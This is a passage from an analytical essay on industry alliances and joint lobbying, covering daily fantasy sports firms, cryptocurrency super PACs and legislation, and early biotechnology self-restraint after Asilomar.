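Nearly all of the industries that these studies cover survived, partly because researchers have better archives to work with when an industry succeeds. The studies therefore do little to address the lack of research on failed industries, which Aldrich and Fiol pointed out.

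*The Market That Wasn't* (Navis, Fisher and colleagues, 2012) studies American companies that sold groceries online in the late 1990s, a market that failed. Customer numbers grew about as fast as satellite radio's later did, and one forecast put sales at $10.8 billion by 2003. Then in 2001 the best-known company, Webvan, shut down and the number of customers collapsed. Drawing on press releases, news coverage, trade journals and interviews, the researchers argue that the companies never agreed on what an online grocer was, and that firms may have hurt themselves by stressing their differences too early. This would support the idea that a shared definition matters.

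This support is thin, however. Navis and colleagues described their findings as preliminary, and investors were abandoning internet companies of every kind at the time. Whether the case counts as a failure also depends on the period examined, because supermarkets later took up online ordering themselves. The over-the-air television companies also failed, but they had hardly tried to campaign. Neither case shows how often industries that campaigned well together were banned anyway, which would be the most useful thing to know.

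Researchers also choose the turning points in hindsight. Navis and Glynn picked 2002 from their own history of the industry and then compared the years on either side. Any steady trend from 1999 to 2005 would also have made the two periods differ. Their share-price test is stronger because it searches the data for a break, which it found in mid-2002. For pay television, acceptance could be dated to 1972, when the FCC first relaxed its rules on cable, to the court victory of 1977, or to 1985, when the last restrictions fell. An alliance that broke up in 1980 would have outlasted acceptance if we used either of the first two dates, but collapsed before it if we used the third.

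Tests in newer industries are scarce. Gurses and Ozcan offer internet telephone services as a parallel, though they did not study them in the same depth. These services fought the established phone companies for ten years before winning a favourable legal classification in 2005. In *Digitalisation versus regulation*, Gurses, Yakis-Douglas and Ozcan extend the work to three digital technologies and compare the arguments of newcomers and incumbents. *Fueling Market Growth Through Collective Political Action* (2025) notes that few studies have examined how trade associations help new markets form and grow in regulated fields.

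The most important limit of these cases is that none of the alliances asked its members to give up sales. Cable operators paid for advertisements and lawsuits that would let them sell more. Supplement makers wanted fewer restrictions on their products, and the power companies wanted utilities to buy from them. XM and Sirius did hold back before 2002, but only from boasting, and they had few customers to impress then. These cases therefore provide evidence about joint campaigning but very little about joint restraint.

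## The record of daily fantasy sports, from joint defence to attacks on newcomers

FanDuel and DraftKings were still working together more than ten years after their joint petition of 2015. By then they had won legal status for their first product, tried to merge, and moved into a larger business. Their history shows how two allies used acceptance after winning it, a stage that most of the field studies leave out.

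### An exception older than the product

In 2006 Congress passed the Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act, which bars gambling businesses from taking payments for illegal online bets. The Act's definition of a bet excludes fantasy sports that meet certain conditions, which *21st Century Stock Market* (Jessop, 2018) sets out. The organiser must announce the prizes beforehand, and their value cannot depend on how many people enter or what they pay. Results must reflect the entrants' knowledge and skill and be based on athletes' statistics from several real events. They cannot depend on the score of a game or on how one team or one athlete performs.

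Daily contests did not exist in 2006, so it is unclear whether Congress meant to exempt them. The exception applied only to this federal law, and each state kept enforcing its own gambling laws.

FanDuel started in 2009 and DraftKings in 2012. By 2015 FanDuel had raised $362.5 million and DraftKings $626 million. In the first week of that year's National Football League (NFL) season, FanDuel spent $13.7 million on advertising and DraftKings spent $16.6 million. Customers spent an estimated $3.7 billion on daily contests in 2015.

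The inside-data scandal began when a DraftKings employee accidentally released player data early and, in the same week, won $350,000 on FanDuel. Investigators cleared him, but both companies barred the staff of every daily fantasy company, including their own, from entering contests. This was the closest the two came to joint restraint, and they gave up very little by doing it.

State officials were not reassured, and in November 2015, the month after Nevada's order, New York's attorney general told the two companies to stop taking entries from New Yorkers. By January 2016, nine states, including New York, Illinois and Texas, had halted the contests or were trying to, and six others had already banned them, according to Gottlieb (2016), a lawyer urging Massachusetts to do the same.

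### Winning the word "skill"

The companies argued in their defence that their contests were games of skill, which mattered because most states define gambling by the part that chance plays. Jessop describes three tests. In most states a contest is legal if it involves more skill than chance. In some, it is illegal if chance decides any important element. In a few, any chance at all makes it illegal. A company that can get a legislature to declare its product a game of skill no longer has to pass these tests in court.

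In 2016, 78 lobbyists in 34 states spent an estimated $5 million to $10 million on daily fantasy sports laws, according to the R Street Institute's *Fantasy Sports and Fantasy Regulation*. The think tank's paper argues against restricting newer fantasy companies. In New York, DraftKings and FanDuel both pressed Governor Andrew Cuomo to sign a bill that called fantasy contests legal games of skill. Lower courts struck that law down, but the state's highest court upheld it in 2022. By 2017, 16 states had passed laws on daily fantasy sports.

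It was harder to settle whether the contests were games of skill. Gottlieb cited an analysis in which 1.3 per cent of players won 91 per cent of the profits, and argued that the great majority had little hope of winning except by luck. This mattered because Massachusetts' highest court had ruled in 1944 that a jury could consider whether a game was mostly chance for the great majority of its players. The same figures also look like good evidence of skill, since luck would have spread the winnings more widely. Gottlieb's institute and another campaign group had already told the state's gaming commission that daily fantasy sports was "legally indistinguishable from a privately run lottery". The attorney general chose to regulate the contests instead of closing them.

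The early laws did not obviously favour the two leaders. Colorado required operators with more than 7,500 players in the state to get a licence and pay for an annual independent audit, while smaller ones only had to register. Arkansas mainly imposed an 8 per cent tax.

### One product, several descriptions

The legal scholars John Holden and Marc Edelman and their colleague Christopher McLeod found in *Regulatory Categorization and Arbitrage* (2020) that the companies described the same product differently to different audiences. In a 2015 memo reported by Digiday, Nevada's regulators had already pointed out that both companies described their own businesses as involving "betting" and "wagering" while claiming that skill exempted them from the laws against online gambling.

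Companies have an ordinary commercial reason to describe the same product differently to different audiences. The category that attracts a gambler, an investor or a business partner may also bring in the gambling regulator. An unsettled industry category leaves room for these different descriptions. Using several descriptions also makes it easier to change position later, because the company has never committed to a single account of what it sells.

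The firms' plan to merge, announced in November 2016, exposed another inconsistency. In June 2017 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, voted 2–0 to challenge the merger, together with the attorneys general of California and the District of Columbia. The commission alleged that the merged company would control more than 90 per cent of the US market for paid daily fantasy contests, and that each firm was the other's most significant rival, competing on prices, prize pools and variety. It also alleged that customers were unlikely to see season-long fantasy leagues as a meaningful substitute for daily contests. The 2015 petition had relied on the resemblance between the two games, but if customers had treated them as one market, the merged company would have looked much less dominant. The companies dropped the merger in July 2017, so no court ruled on these allegations.

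The commission also doubted that new firms would enter quickly enough to matter. New firms did gain ground, but several years later and with a different kind of game.

### From fantasy contests to sportsbooks

In May 2018 the Supreme Court struck down a 1992 law that had kept most states from allowing sports betting. LexisNexis describes how DraftKings and FanDuel quickly set up sportsbooks, which take bets on games directly. Betting soon outgrew their original fantasy sports business. Between July 2022 and June 2023, customers downloaded FanDuel's sportsbook app 8.8 million times and its fantasy app 1.2 million times. The figures for DraftKings were 8.4 million and 2.4 million.

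This changed what the two firms wanted from the law. In 2015 they were selling an unlicensed product and needed officials to agree that it was not gambling. Now they held state betting licences, paid the taxes that came with them, and competed with firms that did neither. They lobbied through the Sports Betting Alliance, whose members in 2023 also included BetMGM and Fanatics.

The rivals were newer fantasy companies, mainly PrizePicks and Underdog Fantasy, selling "pick'em" games. The customer chooses several athletes and predicts whether each will finish above or below a set number of points, rebounds or goals. The payout rises with the number of correct predictions. According to a four-state study cited by R Street, PrizePicks had 43.2 per cent of the fantasy market in the first half of 2023, against 31.7 per cent for DraftKings and 13.5 per cent for FanDuel.

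The remaining fantasy companies still had their own trade association, now called the Fantasy Sports and Gaming Association, but its campaign had slowed. In 2024 at least 16 fantasy sports bills came before eight state legislatures, and 12 of them failed. The two leaders' move into sports betting had made things harder for the fantasy industry. Peter Schoenke, who heads the association's government affairs committee, told LexisNexis that fantasy sports had "gotten swept up" in the politics of sports betting.

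### The Wyoming emails

The clearest evidence that the alliance turned on newcomers comes from emails that Legal Sports Report obtained from Wyoming. On 8 February 2023 David Picard, a Cheyenne lobbyist, wrote to a lawyer in the state attorney general's office, naming fantasy companies that he believed were breaking state law and calling what they offered "indistinguishable from sports wagering". Picard had registered as a lobbyist for DraftKings and FanDuel in 2018 and switched his registration to the Sports Betting Alliance in 2022.

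The email reached Charles Moore, the director of the state's gaming commission, who kept Picard informed. In late March Moore hoped to have a letter ready to mail the following week, but in April he apologised for the delay. The commission's letters to PrizePicks and Underdog were dated 5 July, and Moore sent Picard copies the next day.

The commission ordered both companies to stop until they had a sports betting licence or had brought their games within the state's fantasy rules. It warned of fines of up to $3 million and up to three years in jail, but wrote only that the games "appear" to be gambling and "may violate" the law. Months later both companies were still operating in Wyoming and negotiating.

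These emails are strong evidence that the incumbents were bootleggers in Yandle's sense, because they show a request to act against particular competitors and a regulator reporting back on progress. But Wyoming might have acted against the newcomers anyway. Maryland and West Virginia had sent similar orders in 2022, and PrizePicks and Underdog had withdrawn their pick'em games from both states.

More states acted in the months after Wyoming did. Regulators in New York and Michigan proposed bans in August 2023, and their proposals described some fantasy sites' games as "essentially sports betting", according to Holland & Knight (2023), a law firm. In September, Florida's regulator threatened three fantasy companies with legal action, CBS News reported. Legal Sports Report counted eight states that had acted since Cesar Fernandez, FanDuel's head of state government relations, said publicly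 that some fantasy companies were "running illegal sportsbooks". But that count includes Wyoming, whose letters came a week before his remark. For most of these states, the suspicion of lobbying is based on timing. The evidence is stronger for New York, where DraftKings and FanDuel endorsed the ban, according to R Street.

### Unfair exclusion or unlicensed betting?

Jeremy Levine, Underdog's founder, accused DraftKings and FanDuel of lobbying states against him and called it "an open secret". In a statement reported by Business2Community, he said the sudden scrutiny was "not organic" and blamed "the companies with a virtual monopoly in sports gaming". Reason's *Online Sports Betting Giants Place Their Bets Against Growing Rivals*, an opinion piece, describes how casinos once lobbied for bans on online fantasy sports and accuses DraftKings and FanDuel of doing the same to smaller firms. According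 to R Street, a ban would force the newcomers either to abandon their most popular product or to enter the licensed betting market, which is much harder to get into.

The incumbents replied that the newcomers were unlicensed bookmakers. PrizePicks and Underdog sold pick'em games in 30 states, including California and Texas, two states that had rejected sports betting. When a conference moderator asked about pick'em in 2023, FanDuel's chief executive, Amy Howe, said it was up to the states to decide, while DraftKings' chief executive, Jason Robins, said "the same rules should be applied to everybody".

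They could point to a real difference between the two formats. In a traditional daily fantasy contest, customers compete against one another for prizes and the company keeps a share of the entry fees. In pick'em, the customer plays against the company, as in a bet with a bookmaker, so the company gains when the customer loses. A regulator could reasonably treat the two differently.

In 2015, however, DraftKings and FanDuel had based their case on skill, not on who paid the winners, and by that standard the two games are close. In both, customers predict how athletes will perform, and knowledge of the sport helps. R Street argues that pick'em also meets the conditions Congress set in 2006, because the result depends on the statistics of several athletes. If skill was enough to keep the older game from being gambling, the incumbents needed to explain why it was not enough for the newer one.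 In Wyoming, their lobbyist instead argued from resemblance, as the campaigners against daily fantasy sports had done eight years earlier.

### The split over prediction markets

Prediction markets, the next new product, divided the wider gambling industry. They are exchanges on which people buy contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. In the United States a federal agency, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), oversees them. In January 2025 the prediction market company Kalshi began selling contracts on sports results without holding state betting licences or paying state betting taxes. The American Gaming Association, the main lobby for casinos and licensed betting, called such contracts illegal gambling.

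DraftKings and FanDuel chose to enter prediction markets themselves. DraftKings bought Railbird, a federally approved exchange, and FanDuel formed a partnership with the exchange operator CME. In November 2025, ten years after Nevada had told both firms to get a licence, FanDuel's parent company surrendered its Nevada licence and DraftKings withdrew its applications there. According to Bloomberg Government's *FanDuel, DraftKings Leave Nevada Over Predictions Markets Bets* (2025), the state's gaming board said the two intended to engage in "unlawful activities".

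Five days later, DraftKings and FanDuel resigned from the American Gaming Association, before its leaders could vote on their status (Dorson, 2025, *DraftKings, FanDuel Resign From AGA*). Both said they would keep their prediction products out of states with legal sports betting. That meant selling sports contracts in places that had not legalised sports betting, which was much of what they had criticised the pick'em companies for. PrizePicks and Underdog had by then entered prediction markets too, so the old opponents were on the same side, against casino companies such as Caesars and MGM that had stayed out.

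Fanatics left the association in December 2025, also over prediction markets. Bet365 followed in March 2026, complaining that the association concentrated on physical casinos. *The AGA Is in Crisis*, published by the betting site Hello Rookie, says this left the association with no purely online sportsbook among its members. The Sports Betting Alliance held together by taking no common position on prediction markets, since its members disagreed. Kalshi, Coinbase, Robinhood and Crypto.com lobbied through a separate group, the Coalition for Prediction Markets.

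The courts have not settled the matter. In April 2026 one federal appeals court sided with Kalshi (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Prediction market exec says gambling fight could reach Supreme Court by June*). By early November two others had ruled against the company, and New Jersey's appeal was pending at the Supreme Court (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026, *Watchdog cheers appeals court losses for Kalshi as N.J. case awaits*). In late October the CFTC sued Utah to stop it enforcing its gambling laws against Kalshi, and a day later Utah charged the company and its two founders with felonies (Vladeck, 2026, *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess*).

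The CFTC has meanwhile moved towards placing what can be the same wager in two legal categories. In October 2026, according to *CFTC Carves Licensed Sportsbooks Out of the Swap Definition* (Tupikova, 2026), the agency issued a rule that keeps licensed sportsbooks outside the definition of a swap, a type of financial contract under federal control, and proposed another that would put event contracts inside it. DraftKings and FanDuel sell both sportsbook bets and event contracts, so if both rules stand, their customers could back the same team either with a bet under state law or by buying a financial product on an exchange.

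On 4 December the CFTC approved a further rule on contracts involving listed sensitive activities, including gaming (Newsroom America, *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities*, 2026). Two days later a lawyer for Kalshi argued that the rule made one of the appeals court losses moot (Sieroty, *Kalshi attorney argues CFTC final rule makes Ninth Circuit ruling moot*, 2026).

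DraftKings and FanDuel depend less on the outcome than Kalshi does, because their sportsbooks are well established. They took 71 per cent of sports betting revenue in the states that reported figures for the first nine months of 2025. In August 2026 the NFL signed new multi-year deals with both as sportsbooks and shut out prediction markets (Tupikova, *The NFL Brings DraftKings and FanDuel Back and Locks Out Prediction Markets*, 2026). But their prediction products have revived an old accusation. A Florida lawsuit challenges DraftKings' products and tests the Seminole Tribe's exclusive right to offer sports betting in the state (ReadWrite, *DraftKings Lawsuit Tests Florida Prediction-Market Rules*, 2026).

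### Did the alliance last?

The alliance between the two firms still exists, so it passes the first test of durability. They campaigned together in 2015, planned a merger in 2016, lobbied through one alliance in 2023 and left the casino association on the same day in 2025. This fits the prediction of repeated-game theory that two large firms can sustain cooperation, but not its prediction that alliances weaken once the threat has passed. One likely reason is that the firms needed official permission again for each new business, so the threat never passed for long. The wider associations fared worse because their members made money in different ways. A casino with buildings and mortgages loses if betting moves to federally regulated exchanges, while an online company can move with it.

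The alliance fails the second test, whether the terms held. In 2015 its members maintained that a paid contest on athletes' statistics was a game of skill and needed no gambling licence. By 2023 they had licences, and their lobbyist was asking officials to class a similar contest as gambling. Since 2025 they have sold sports contracts that several states regard as unlicensed betting. Each time, the two firms changed their position on what counts as gambling in the direction that suited them, although each position can be defended separately and Robins' appeal for equal rules was fair as far as it went.

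The third test, whether members did what they promised, applies only to the 2015 ban on employees entering contests. It is unknown whether staff obeyed the ban at first. Colorado's fantasy sports law later barred operators from letting employees or their families play, so part of the promise is now required by law there.

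## The record of cryptocurrency, where shared political money outlasted agreement on the rules

DraftKings and FanDuel sold nearly the same product, so a rule that suited one usually suited the other. Cryptocurrency firms' businesses differ more. Cryptocurrencies are digital tokens, such as bitcoin. A network of computers, rather than a bank, records who owns them. Exchanges such as Coinbase and Kraken run markets in tokens and charge for trades. Issuers such as Ripple create tokens and sell them. Investors such as the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz fund exchanges and issuers, and also hold tokens.

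For years, cryptocurrency firms all faced the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces US law on shares, bonds and other securities. Anyone selling a security to the public must normally register it, and anyone running a securities market must register too. In 1946 the Supreme Court ruled that an investment counts as a security if people put money into a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others. The SEC argued that most tokens met this test. If it was right, issuers had made illegal sales, exchanges had run illegal markets, and investors held assets that Americans could hardly trade. In December 2020 the SEC sued Ripple over $1.3 billion in sales of its token, XRP.

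The firms agreed that this should stop, but they wanted different rules in its place. Ripple needed the law to say that its token wasn't a security. An exchange with staff and offices could accept registration if the regulator let it list plenty of tokens. Registration was much harder for decentralised finance (DeFi), software that lets people trade and lend tokens directly with one another, often with no company to hold a licence.

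### The Crypto Rating Council

In September 2019 Coinbase, Kraken, Bittrex, Circle, Genesis, Grayscale, Anchorage and Cumberland founded the Crypto Rating Council. The council scored tokens from 1 to 5 by how closely they resembled securities under the 1946 test. Bitcoin scored 1, XRP 4 and Maker 4.5.

The council's scores gave members a common answer when officials asked how they chose what to sell, but a member could keep selling a token whatever its score. Members were also scoring tokens that they traded themselves. Coinbase suspended trading in XRP only after the SEC had sued Ripple, more than a year after XRP received its score of 4. Since members had no obligation to sell less than firms that stayed out, the council was a form of joint campaigning.

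The council did not work as a legal defence either. Between January 2023 and October 2024 the SEC sued five of the eight founders: Genesis, Bittrex, Coinbase, Kraken and Cumberland. In its complaint against Coinbase, the SEC used the council as evidence, arguing that Coinbase had listed tokens with high scores and so had known the risk. Any voluntary code that grades dangers without requiring members to act on the grades could be used against them in the same way.

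### The exchange bill and the fall of FTX

The firms' first serious quarrel over legislation came in 2022. The leaders of the Senate Agriculture Committee had introduced a bill to give the CFTC, a much smaller regulator than the SEC, power over trading in many tokens. Its best-known supporter was Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the exchange FTX. In October a draft of the bill leaked, and Bankman-Fried published his own proposals. He suggested that some people who ran websites giving Americans access to DeFi might need licences, but that the software itself should not. DeFi developers and investors accused him of giving away their business to protect his own. That would be the bootlegger's strategy that Yandle described, although nobody has proved that it was Bankman-Fried's motive.

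On 6 November Changpeng Zhao, who ran the larger exchange Binance, announced that Binance would sell its holding of FTX's own token and would not support people who "lobby against other industry players behind their backs". Customers rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX went bankrupt five days later. FTX had lent customers' deposits to Bankman-Fried's trading firm, and about $8 billion was missing. This, rather than the lobbying quarrel, was the underlying cause of the bankruptcy.

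FTX's collapse hurt other firms, as the idea of a reputation commons would suggest. Genesis froze withdrawals within a week, trapping about $900 million that belonged to customers of the exchange Gemini, and was bankrupt by January. The exchange bill did not pass. The SEC sued a series of large companies in 2023, but it had been investigating several of them before FTX failed, so it is unclear how many of these cases the collapse caused.

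### A fund that needed no agreed bill

The industry's next joint effort was Fairshake, a super PAC launched in late 2023. A super PAC is an American committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. One affiliate, Defend American Jobs, supports Republicans, and another, Protect Progress, supports Democrats. Citation Needed's *FairShake*, a profile compiled from election filings, lists Coinbase, Ripple and Andreessen Horowitz as the main donors and reports that the fund's advertisements typically don't mention cryptocurrency.

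By the end of May 2024, Andreessen Horowitz had committed $47 million to Fairshake and Ripple had just announced a gift of $25 million (Fortune, 2024). A few days later, Fortune (2024) reported that Fairshake had spent more than $10.7 million against Katie Porter, a Democrat who lost a Senate primary in California that March. *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) puts spending by all crypto super PACs in the 2024 elections at $132.9 million, across 67 House and Senate seats. Molly White, who also runs the site that profiles Fairshake, is a critic of the industry, but her totals come from official filings.

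Fairshake backed sympathetic candidates in both parties, spending about $10 million each to help the Democrats Elissa Slotkin and Ruben Gallego win Senate seats. Its largest sum, $40.1 million, went into the Ohio Senate race, where Sherrod Brown, the Democratic chairman of the Senate Banking Committee and a critic of cryptocurrency, lost his seat. Fairshake claimed credit for his defeat, but Donald Trump carried Ohio by 11 points the same day and Brown lost by less than four, so Brown might well have lost without the fund's money.

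### The GENIUS Act

The new Trump administration removed most of the immediate threat. In February 2025 the SEC dropped its case against Coinbase, and it later dropped others. Paul Atkins, who had advised the industry, became the agency's chairman.

In July 2025 Congress passed the GENIUS Act, the industry's first major federal law, with many Democrats in favour. The Act covers stablecoins, tokens meant to hold a fixed value, usually one dollar. Approved issuers must hold a dollar of cash, short-term government debt or similar assets for every dollar of tokens, and their tokens do not count as securities.

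Banks feared that customers would move deposits into stablecoins. Congress therefore barred issuers from paying interest to holders but left room for others to do so, as Roll Call's *Stablecoin yield rule revives crypto vs. banking industry fight* (2026) explains. Suppose a customer keeps $1,000 in USDC, the dollar stablecoin that Circle issues, and the government debt behind it pays 4 per cent, or $40 a year. Circle can't pay any of that to the customer, but it shares its income with Coinbase, which can pay "rewards" to customers who hold USDC.

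This arrangement hurt very few crypto firms, and the industry stayed united in public. But the law's success drew new opposition from the banks, which called the exchanges' rewards a loophole and asked Congress to close it in the next bill.

### Coinbase breaks with its allies

That bill was the Digital Asset Market Clarity Act, which the House had also passed in July 2025. It would divide oversight of tokens between the SEC and the CFTC, with most going to the CFTC, according to NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026). The industry wanted it more than the stablecoin law because without it a later president could appoint regulators who would start suing again.

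On Monday 12 January 2026 the Senate Banking Committee released more than 270 pages of new text for a crypto bill and planned to amend and vote on it that Thursday. On Wednesday evening Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, withdrew his support, writing, "We'd rather have no bill than a bad bill" (Schwartz 2026, *Landmark crypto bill on knife's edge as Coinbase CEO pulls support*). The committee postponed its session that night.

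Coinbase was nearly alone among the large firms in opposing the bill. Kraken's co-chief executive publicly supported it. Chris Dixon, who leads Andreessen Horowitz's crypto business, wrote that it was time to move the bill forward, and Ripple's chief executive said his company would keep negotiating. McDonald's *Coinbase Breaks With Senate Crypto Bill as Banking Committee Heads to Showdown* also places Circle, whose stablecoin Coinbase's rewards promoted, and the lobbying group Coin Center on the other side from Coinbase. Andreessen Horowitz and Ripple, two of Fairshake's three main donors, were therefore publicly at odds with Coinbase, the third.

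Coinbase most likely split from the rest of the industry over money. Stablecoins brought it $355 million in the third quarter of 2025, nearly 20 per cent of its revenue, according to *Why Coinbase split with Andreessen Horowitz and the crypto industry* (Schwartz, 2026). The committee's text already banned most payments for simply holding stablecoins but allowed loyalty and promotional schemes. An amendment from Senators Angela Alsobrooks and Thom Tillis would have restricted these schemes further. The other firms cared less about rewards than about getting a law passed.

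Armstrong also objected to the bill's treatment of DeFi, tokenized company shares and the SEC's powers. *Coinbase pulled support for Senate crypto legislation* (The Block, 2026) cites a person familiar with the decision as saying that no single issue had caused it, and that Coinbase had seen whole sections of the bill for the first time that week. It is also uncertain whether Armstrong stopped the vote. Cody Carbone, who runs a trade association called the Digital Chamber, suspected that the committee lacked a majority anyway, but he warned that it was hard to lobby from a position of strength while senators were hearing different views from the industry.

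### Why the bill failed in September

The split did not last, and by September Coinbase was urging senators to pass the bill. Its vice chair, Ryan VanGrack, called it "the best opportunity we have ever had" to regulate the industry. The text had changed by then, and the latest version gave regulators a year to define which rewards were too much like bank interest. If smaller banks lost too many deposits, regulators could also stop payments they had previously allowed. This postponed the fight over who would keep the stablecoin income, which may have made it easier for Coinbase to return, though it had other objections too.

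On 15 September the Senate voted 49 to 50 on a motion to take up the bill, according to EconoTimes' *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules* (2026). That was well short of the 60 votes such a motion normally needs. Republicans had released revised text just before the vote, but Democrats had little reason to support it, as Williams noted beforehand in *New crypto bill looks at stablecoin yield, but passage still unlikely* (2026).

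By then the quarrel between the firms was no longer the main obstacle. Democrats thought the rules were too lenient, and many wanted to ban officials from profiting from cryptocurrency, a measure aimed at the Trump family's crypto businesses. *Senate Republicans say crypto bill likely to fail* (Everett, 2026) reports that Tillis, a Republican, said a week before the vote that the bill would fail unless the White House helped bridge the gap on ethics. The January split may have done some damage by pushing the vote closer to the elections, but nobody can show that the bill would have passed in an earlier vote.

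The industry did better with regulators. In October the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued its final rule on stablecoin interest. The rule bars exchanges from paying customers merely for holding or using stablecoins, but the agency will judge rewards for other activities case by case. An earlier draft had presumed such arrangements illegal unless the firm could show otherwise. The Blockchain Association, a crypto trade group, had asked for the change, and the American Bankers Association attacked it.

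The Clarity Act was still pending in mid-November (Daodu, 2026, *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*). It lapses unless Congress passes it before the new members take their seats on 3 January 2027. The crypto exchange Bybit and a research firm reported that passage by then was possible but unlikely (Bulusu, 2026, *Democratic Senate can't thwart crypto rules but may slow regulatory process*).

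### What the money did in 2026

The crypto super PACs spent more in 2026 than in 2024 but spread the money more thinly. The figures below come from White's election-night guide.

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total spent | $132.9 million | $170.5 million |
| House and Senate seats | 67 | 100 |
| Median per seat | $817,000 | $367,000 |
| Largest race | Ohio Senate, $40.1 million | Ohio Senate, $64 million |

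Fairshake and its affiliates accounted for $154.5 million of the 2026 total. They spent $74.8 million supporting Republicans, $30.5 million supporting Democrats and $35.7 million opposing Democrats. They spent nothing opposing Republicans. In general elections, crypto groups no longer spent more than about $1 million to help any Democrat.

Brown ran for the Senate again in Ohio and won. *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that Bryan Steil, the Republican who chaired the House subcommittee on digital assets, lost his seat in Wisconsin despite nearly $2 million of crypto money. The fund's clearest success was in Nebraska, where it spent $13.5 million against the independent Dan Osborn, and Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican who had voted for the Clarity Act, kept his seat. Democrats won control of Congress.

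Fairshake's spokesman told a newsletter that its candidates had won 86 of 93 races, about 92 per cent. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives a slightly different count, which shows that the high rate came mostly from backing favourites. The fund won all 74 races in which its candidate was the clear or likely favourite, and 10 of the 18 that were competitive. About half of its money went to candidates who lost. Crypto groups spent nearly the same sum, about $150,000, in each of 26 seats, which looks more like a reward for loyalty than an attempt to change the result.

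A win rate is almost useless as a measure of influence, because the fund chooses its races and can raise the rate by choosing safe ones. The 10 wins in 18 close races are also inconclusive. The money may have done nothing, or it may have saved several candidates who would otherwise have lost in a bad year for Republicans. The results in Ohio are a reason not to credit the money with too much. Crypto groups spent heavily against the same man there twice. He lost in a good year for Republicans and won in a good year for Democrats, even though the groups spent more the second time.

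The fund may have had more effect on politicians who never faced its advertisements. Mike Rogers, a Michigan Republican, said in 2017 that he was "not a big fan of Bitcoin", but he had become friendlier by the time he ran for the Senate in 2024 (White 2026, *Crypto super PACs have hundreds of millions ready to spend*). He may have hoped for the industry's support, though Fairshake spent more than $10 million supporting his opponent. Fear of the fund could also have won votes for the GENIUS Act, but most Republicans supported that law anyway, and no one knows how many Democrats would have opposed it without the fund. The money can also hurt candidates. Some progressive Democrats won primaries in 2026 by attacking their opponents' ties to the industry (Lang and Price 2026, *Crypto's midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins*).

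### Who kept paying

For the 2026 elections, Coinbase gave Fairshake's network $64.3 million, Ripple $48.5 million and Andreessen Horowitz $24 million, together about 93 per cent of the $147.1 million the network raised. Hundreds of other crypto firms stood to gain from friendlier laws but gave little or nothing, much as Olson would have expected.

Fairshake's group of donors began to shrink before the quarrel over the Clarity Act became public. Gemini's founders, Cameron and Tyler Winklevoss, had given Fairshake $5 million for 2024. For 2026 they gave it nothing and put more than $21 million into the Digital Freedom Fund, which supports candidates allied with Trump. Kraken moved its smaller gift to the same fund. Andreessen Horowitz gave Fairshake about half as much as before and put $25 million into a similar fund for artificial intelligence companies. The Winklevosses and Kraken seem to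 have left over which party to back. The shrinking partly fits the prediction that alliances weaken once a threat recedes, because the SEC had by then dropped its main cases. But the three largest donors remained, and a new president could bring the threat back.

At the end of January 2026, two weeks after Armstrong's post, Fairshake announced that it had more than $193 million. "We are united behind our mission," its spokesman said, according to Axios' *Leading crypto PAC has already raised $193M for 2026* (2026). The fund later spent most of that money, and Ricketts's supporters and critics could both see whose side it was on. But every gift that Citation Needed lists from the three main donors dates from before the split, the last from December 2025. The filings therefore show that the firms left their money in a common fund while they disagreed, but not that any of the three was willing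 to add more.

Firms could share the fund while disagreeing about the bill because they had to agree only on which politicians were hostile. The bill determined which companies could earn money from stablecoins, so a clause that cost Andreessen Horowitz little could cost Coinbase a large part of its revenue. The bill was also the only time lawmakers asked one of the main donors to give up a profitable product so that the industry could gain acceptance, and Coinbase withdrew its support for the bill two days after the text came out.

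## The record of biotechnology, from gene-splicing rules to screening DNA orders

Since 2009, companies that make DNA to order have paid to screen their customers' orders and have refused those that look dangerous. This is a smaller sacrifice than the one Coinbase rejected when it would not give up a profitable product for the sake of its industry's bill, but it is joint restraint on safety grounds, which none of the industries covered so far attempted. For the previous 30 years, biotechnology firms had mostly followed rules that other people wrote.

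### Scientists held back first

In 1974 a group of American biologists asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria might escape and cause disease. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. According to Time's *Doomsday*, they voted to keep the ban on the most worrying experiments and to press the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to set safety levels for the rest. The biochemist Maxine Singer (1977) told California legislators that the scientists had acted before anyone had shown that the experiments could produce a dangerous organism.

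The people who paused gene-splicing experiments were mostly academics, who competed for discoveries rather than customers and relied on public grants. Genentech, the best-known early company to use the technique, was not founded until 1976. Popular accounts, including many that hold Asilomar up as a model for AI, often miss this and describe the pause as an industry restraining itself.

In June 1976 the NIH published guidelines for gene-splicing that bound only the research it paid for. Other federal agencies soon agreed to impose them on the researchers they funded, but a drug company spending its own money could still ignore them. Most companies chose to comply anyway, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982).

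Companies most likely followed the guidelines because they expected worse rules otherwise. *The Recombinant DNA Act*, Burke Zimmerman's paper for a House subcommittee, described one bill as a two-year measure that would extend the guidelines' safety requirements to private work. Senator Edward Kennedy sponsored another bill. Cities, starting with Cambridge, Massachusetts, were also writing rules, so a company might have had to meet different standards in each place. The strongest argument for a new law was that the guidelines did not bind private laboratories, and companies weakened that argument by following the guidelines anyway. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's model would predict this. Compliance was probably also easy for most companies, since they recruited from university laboratories that already worked this way.

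Companies also used the freedom the guidelines left them. The strictest conditions applied to natural human genes, so Genentech made human insulin in 1978 with synthetic DNA. A rival group from Harvard took its work on the natural gene to a high-security laboratory in England.

None of the bills became law, but companies' good behaviour was probably not the main cause. By April 1977 several of the scientists behind the original guidelines had decided that they had greatly overstated the danger, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*. That June, 137 people at a scientific conference signed a letter to Congress opposing Kennedy's bill. The NIH then relaxed the guidelines. Compliance became easier as the threat of legislation faded, so we can't tell from this episode whether companies would have kept to the original, stricter rules once Congress had lost interest.

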